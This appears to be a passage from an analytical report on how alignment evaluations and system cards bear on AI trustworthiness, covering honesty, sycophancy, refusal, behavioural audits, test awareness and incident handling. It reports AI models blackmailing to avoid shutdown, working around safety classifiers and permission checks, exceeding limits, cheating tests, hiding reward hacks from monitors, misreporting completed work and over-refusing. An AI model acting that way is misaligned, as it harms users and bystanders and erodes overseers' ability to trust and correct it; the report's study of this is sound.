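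The other qualities have moved to separate parts. Part 2 covers transparency, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and DIN dates the draft January 2027. DIN's project page dates the draft of Part 3, on human oversight, September 2026. Work on the parts on accuracy and robustness, which DIN lists as Parts 4 and 5, began only in August 2026.

So far, the European standards address trustworthiness mainly through processes and through features that let people inspect and supervise a system, and no part treats trustworthiness as a single score. The parts on accuracy and robustness, which will need measures, are the least advanced.

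Dividing the work this way is sensible, but it creates another way to narrow the meaning of trustworthiness. If the draft of Part 1 becomes a standard, a company could truthfully advertise that its program follows "Part 1 of the AI trustworthiness framework" because it keeps good logs, even if it misreads a third of its scans. The standards bodies also plan an overview of the standards and their key terms, but StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes it as purely informative, with no presumption of conformity. The purchasing officer will have to check which part the company followed and ask separately for the error rates.

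## What alignment evaluations measure and leave out

If the hospital is buying a language-model assistant, its purchasing officer will need more than error rates, because an assistant can also flatter a doctor or ignore an instruction. The usual evidence about such behaviour is the system card, a report that a developer publishes on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Many of these tests are alignment evaluations, which check whether a system behaves as its developers and users intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, about 50 of them on alignment. (Fable and Mythos are the same model, with stronger safeguards against misuse in Fable.)

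Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) offer a way to judge how much of trust these tests cover. They argue in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* that justified trust in an assistant depends on the competence and alignment of both the assistant and its developer. A travel assistant might be good at finding flights and try to find the best one for its user, but the user could still lose out if the developer was slow to fix a booking fault or sold the user's travel plans to advertisers.

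### Honesty, flattery and refusal

Tests of honesty under pressure check whether a model changes its answers when it has a reason to lie. In MASK, a benchmark Anthropic uses, testers ask neutral questions to find out what the model believes, then put it in a situation that rewards a different answer, such as speaking for a company with an embarrassing product. A model that gives the same wrong answer both times is mistaken but honest, so the test separates honesty from accuracy.

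Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. Deployers give a model standing instructions in a system prompt. When those instructions included asserting something the model knew to be false, it complied more often if it judged the harm to be low. A shop could use this to make a chatbot falsely tell every customer that an item was nearly sold out. Even if each lie were small, customers would have good reason to trust the chatbot less.

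Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. In a typical test, a simulated user disputes a correct answer, and the testers count how often the model gives in. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 on user-provided prompts, which are probably more like ordinary conversation than invented ones. *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for mental-health support, where agreeing with a distressed person's beliefs can do harm. Resistance to sycophancy is one of its eight dimensions. Of the 12 models tested, the six general-purpose ones had significant weaknesses in resisting sycophancy, and none of the 12 did well on all eight dimensions.

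Sycophancy tests are relevant to benevolence, because flattery can keep people using a model without helping them. But a model that never changed its answers would pass a test in which users' objections were always wrong, even though it would also reject correct objections. A good test should therefore include cases where the user is right.

Refusal tests likewise need both harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. It handled single harmful messages slightly worse than Claude Opus 5, mainly those about illegal drugs. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic also tested it as an agent on coding and computer tasks, without the safeguards the company adds for customers. Of the models compared, Opus 5.5 helped with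 legitimate security work most often and refused malicious requests least often.

Refusing harmful requests mostly protects people other than the user. A model's refusal to help stalkers, for example, greatly benefits the people they target but does little for a user who wants help with a tax return.

### Giving a model a chance to misbehave

Other tests put a model in a situation where cheating, sabotage or deceit would help it reach a goal. In experiments reported in 2025, models blackmailed a fictional user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes newer cases in which models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data or coached whistleblowers. These case studies show that a failure can happen, but not how often it happens in ordinary use.

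Some alignment evaluations measure how often models cheat. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's card for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports tests in which models operated a computer through its screen and were given prompts meant to discourage cheating. Mythos Preview cheated 3.8% of the time, compared with 20.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31.6% for Claude Opus 4.6. In December, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covered a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

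The title of that article expresses a common reason for studying small-scale cheating. *Why do models task game* provides some evidence for it. Across the many models compared, those that cheated more on agent tasks also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that doesn't exist. A general tendency to bluff could explain this, but so could differences in what developers care about when they train models.

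*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a more realistic design, based on honeypots from computer security. Google's models do coding tasks in the company's real alignment research code. Each task includes an opportunity that would help a misaligned model pursue its own goals, but that a model doing its job would have no reason to take. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

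### Automated behavioural audits

Anthropic calls its automated behavioural audit the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. According to *Automated Behavioral Audit*, Anthropic's researchers wrote about 1,150 scenarios for testing Mythos Preview and ran two sessions on each. In each session, a language model acting as an investigator writes the system prompt, the user's messages and the results of any tools the tested model tries to use. The investigator can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A separate judge model then scores the tested model's behaviour on roughly 30 dimensions, including safety, honesty and character.

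Claude Opus 5.5 did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure in an audit of about 2,000 scenarios, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) adds that the model was much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it was given.

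An audit of this size can easily miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1 caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Together with cases of launching helper agents with permission checks disabled, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses. If a behaviour occurs in one session in 10,000, the chance of seeing it at least once in 2,300 sessions is

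1 − 0.9999²³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. The investigator improves these odds by steering conversations towards trouble, but only towards kinds of trouble that somebody thought to write a scenario about.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also raises the concern that the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model they evaluate. If Claude models share a blind spot for, say, an overconfident tone in medical advice, a Claude judge may miss it. Agreement between several such judges would then be weak evidence. *Construct validity* concludes that some of the card's verdicts are stated with more confidence than the methods justify, but not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

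### Where the tests fall

The table compares the tests with the four things that justified trust requires on the account by Manzini and colleagues.

| Justified trust requires | Evidence that bears on it | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| A competent assistant | Capability benchmarks, factual questions, impossible tasks | Do users rely on it for the right things? Does it warn them when they shouldn't? |
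| An aligned assistant | Tests of honesty, sycophancy and refusal, temptation scenarios, behavioural audits | Does the good behaviour last outside the tests? |
| A competent developer | Testing by outsiders, incident reports | Does the developer notice failures and repair the damage? |
| An aligned developer | Public commitments and the record of keeping them | Does it keep its word? How does it treat people who aren't its users? |

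All five kinds of alignment test are in the second row. This is reasonable for a report about a model, but users depend on what is listed in all four rows.

### Does good behaviour last outside the tests?

A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. Anthropic looks for this by examining the model's internal activity during the audit. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the activity connects the model's belief that it is being tested to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more:

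| Model | Share of audit transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures don't reveal whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, and cheema's complaint is that Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 offers little or no estimate of this. The omission matters because a model could improve its score just by getting better at spotting tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the scenarios it takes to be real and 1% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of them, its measured rate is

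0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 5% = 3.4%

If a later version recognises 80%, the rate falls to 1.8%, although its behaviour in situations that it takes to be real hasn't changed.

The best existing attempt to measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour is to weaken the model's internal representation of being tested and run the audit again. Anthropic's result for Opus 4.6, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, was that some misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, with little effect elsewhere. So the tests probably made Opus 4.6 look a little better than it was.

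Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. A reader's comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* notes that Google's researchers saw recognition both improve and worsen behaviour, and that it worsened when a model concluded it was supposed to pass a test of its ability to deceive. Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the scenarios also reduced sabotage, so some of the measured sabotage may have been a response to the wording.

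A measure can improve while behaviour gets worse, as happened in a small Google training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

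If the 26% rise in those features reflects an equal rise in hacks, there were 1,260 hacks at the end of training for every 1,000 at the start. The number of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459. A researcher who only counted mentions of hacking would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

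The quality most people care about here is a stable disposition. Developers could provide better evidence of it by publishing how much a model's behaviour changes when it is less aware of being tested, and by comparing audits with records of real use. But even a model that behaved identically in every test could behave differently in a situation that no test resembled. Tests can therefore provide evidence of a stable disposition but cannot prove it, which is also true of observing people.

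### Do users rely on the model when they should?

Alignment evaluations usually use simulated users, which can't be misled the way people can. No section heading in the Fable 5.1 card mentions whether people accept the model's good answers and reject its bad ones.

Anthropic does recruit people for other purposes. It had participants use Mythos 5.2 on demanding scientific tasks to find out how much the model might help with dangerous work. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed the task in 16 hours without the model, and in another, 14 of 16 said so. But Anthropic found that the model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited research that was only superficially relevant.

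Participants could find such a model indispensable and still accept its worst suggestions. In the same kind of exercise, researchers could record each suggestion, have experts mark it as good or bad, and count how often participants followed each kind. Measures of over-reliance and under-reliance already exist, but the most advanced attempts to use them are in academic experiments, such as the one by Schemmer and colleagues, not in system cards. For tasks with answers that experts can check, someone only has to decide to run the study. Experts have no fixed standard for marking suggestions about open-ended choices, such as whether to take a job abroad.

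### Does the model warn people when they shouldn't trust it?

A trustworthy adviser sometimes refers people to someone else, and Xiong and colleagues test whether models do this in mental-health support. They check whether a model moves from ordinary conversation to urgent help or a referral when the risk becomes too high for it to handle. Another language model uses clinical guidelines to rate the response from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). This test is closer to what users need than the usual "I don't know" tests, because the model has to recognise a limit on its role as well as a gap in its knowledge.

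Some evaluations of agents test whether they stop to ask before doing something risky. In the framework by Raza and colleagues, a system that scores below 80% on asking for confirmation can't get more than 1 out of 4 for human oversight, whatever else it does well. Recent cards also include impossible tasks, where the right response is to report that the task can't be done.

Developers know about many limits that may never appear in a model's answers. According to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1, output quality varies by language, but most people who write to the model in Swahili won't read the card. Evaluators could ask the same medical question in 20 languages, measure accuracy in each, and check whether the model gives more warnings where it is less accurate. This test would be easy to run with existing methods.

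Warnings about a model's motives are harder to get than warnings about its ignorance. An honest but ignorant assistant has no reason to hide its ignorance, but an assistant that favours its maker's products has a reason to hide that. Its silence looks the same as that of an assistant with nothing to disclose. The warning therefore has to come from outside the system, and improving the assistant's own warnings can't close this gap, even in principle.

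### Who repairs the damage?

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

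In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two months it took to detect and report the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (October 2026).

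An audit score for acting outside set limits would cover sending the tip but not the two months that followed. People judge each other's trustworthiness partly by what they do after a mistake. A trustworthy employee who had sent the tip by accident would have phoned the police the same day, even at the risk of getting into trouble.

The nearest existing tests check whether a model is honest about its work. Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task. But *Why do models task game* describes how hard such misreporting can be to catch, because the model's written reasoning often contains no plan to deceive, only something like "Let me summarize what I've done." Anthropic added scenarios based on real incidents to its testing of Opus 5.5. It could extend them past the point where something goes wrong. For example, testers could let a model delete the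 wrong file, continue the session for an hour, and record whether it notices, tells the user and restores the file.

The developer's part is just as measurable. A company could publish how long it took to detect each incident and inform the people affected, and what it did for them. One incident with a two-month delay is too little to judge Anthropic by, but figures for every incident over several years would be good evidence of how competent it is. The developer remains responsible for the harm and for compensating people, even if the model learns to apologise well.

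### Does the developer keep its commitments?

Testing a model can't show whether the company that made it keeps its safety commitments, but outsiders can compare what the company promised with what it did. In 2024, Google and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google broke them in 2025 when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kahn and Nolan, in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, reported that the company published the model's safety report weeks after the release, and that an AI governance expert called the report "meager".

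PauseAI campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the dates are public and anyone can check them. A more useful record would list every commitment by every large developer, with a deadline and an independent verdict.

Even a perfect record would favour companies that promise little, because a company can't miss a goal it hasn't set. Hawley's account of trustworthiness has the same weakness. In November, Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, which is supposed to set out some of the company's highest-priority goals in public, had no goal for alignment.

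Independent testers could help, but they often work on the developer's terms. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before its release under an unpaid agreement, with ten business days of access for its capability tests. METR wrote a summary, Anthropic had the opportunity to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses these terms and explains that it was studying how far the model might speed up AI research, and that the summary doesn't assess whether the model has particular alignment properties. A reader who knew only that METR had tested the model before release could easily assume that the tests covered alignment.

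### What about people who never chose to use it?

The Philadelphia detectives weren't using Claude, so they are neither A nor B in "A trusts B to do X", and tests of whether a model serves its user could overlook them. A third party's interests can also conflict with the user's, as when a landlord asks an assistant to find a reason to evict a tenant.

Existing tests partly protect people outside the conversation. Refusal tests cover requests to harm them, and bias tests cover some of the ways a model might treat them unfairly. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 includes one of the most direct attempts, a test of whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries. Programmers download shared code from these online libraries, so a harmful package could hurt people who had no part in the conversation that produced it.

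Researchers could measure much more of an agent's effect on people other than its user by adding bystanders to their scenarios. When the agent completes a task, a judge could also score what happened to everyone else the task affected. Those scores would measure whether people are protected, which is different from whether they trust the system. A landlord's assistant may treat a tenant fairly, and the tenant may still object to its having any role in the decision. A good score is no substitute for the tenant's consent, and whether the tenant should have a say is a question for law and politics.

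### What the reports claim

Developers could fairly reply that nobody designed these evaluations to certify trustworthiness. A crash test measures what happens to a car at a certain speed, and nobody complains that it doesn't assess the manufacturer's honesty. On this view, alignment evaluations test for particular dangers, and other people are responsible for assessing whatever the evaluations leave out.

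The reports mostly support this reply. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) describes tests of "specific safety-relevant behaviors". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) covers severe risks in four areas, including cybersecurity, and takes only an exploratory approach to misalignment. By October 2026, Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon had a separate alignment assessment that included cheating and overreach. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing of Opus 5.5 "still has limits". Its card for Fable 5.1 has sections on the audit's possible blind spots and on the reliability of the whole alignment assessment.

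The wording of the results is usually careful too. Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". That is a claim about a test, and the evidence supports it. Without the last five words, it becomes a claim about the model, which is the fourth step of narrowing. This omission is more likely in what journalists, customers and regulators say than in the card itself.

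However, Anthropic also uses its evidence to judge the overall risk that misalignment will lead to catastrophic harm. This judgement covers dangers that no single test was designed to detect, so Anthropic couldn't tell a purchasing officer that it only looks for specific dangers. But a low risk of catastrophe doesn't show that a model is trustworthy, since the same model could flatter its users every day.

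*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and concluded that safety scores can improve while the alignment they are meant to represent remains uncertain. It recommends reporting capability, behaviour under pressure and the developer's disclosures separately instead of combining them into one safety score.

Anthropic's judgements illustrate why the separation is useful. When it released Mythos 5.1 in early September, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. Three weeks later, Opus 5.5 got the best audit scores of any model so far, but Anthropic left its estimate at "low".
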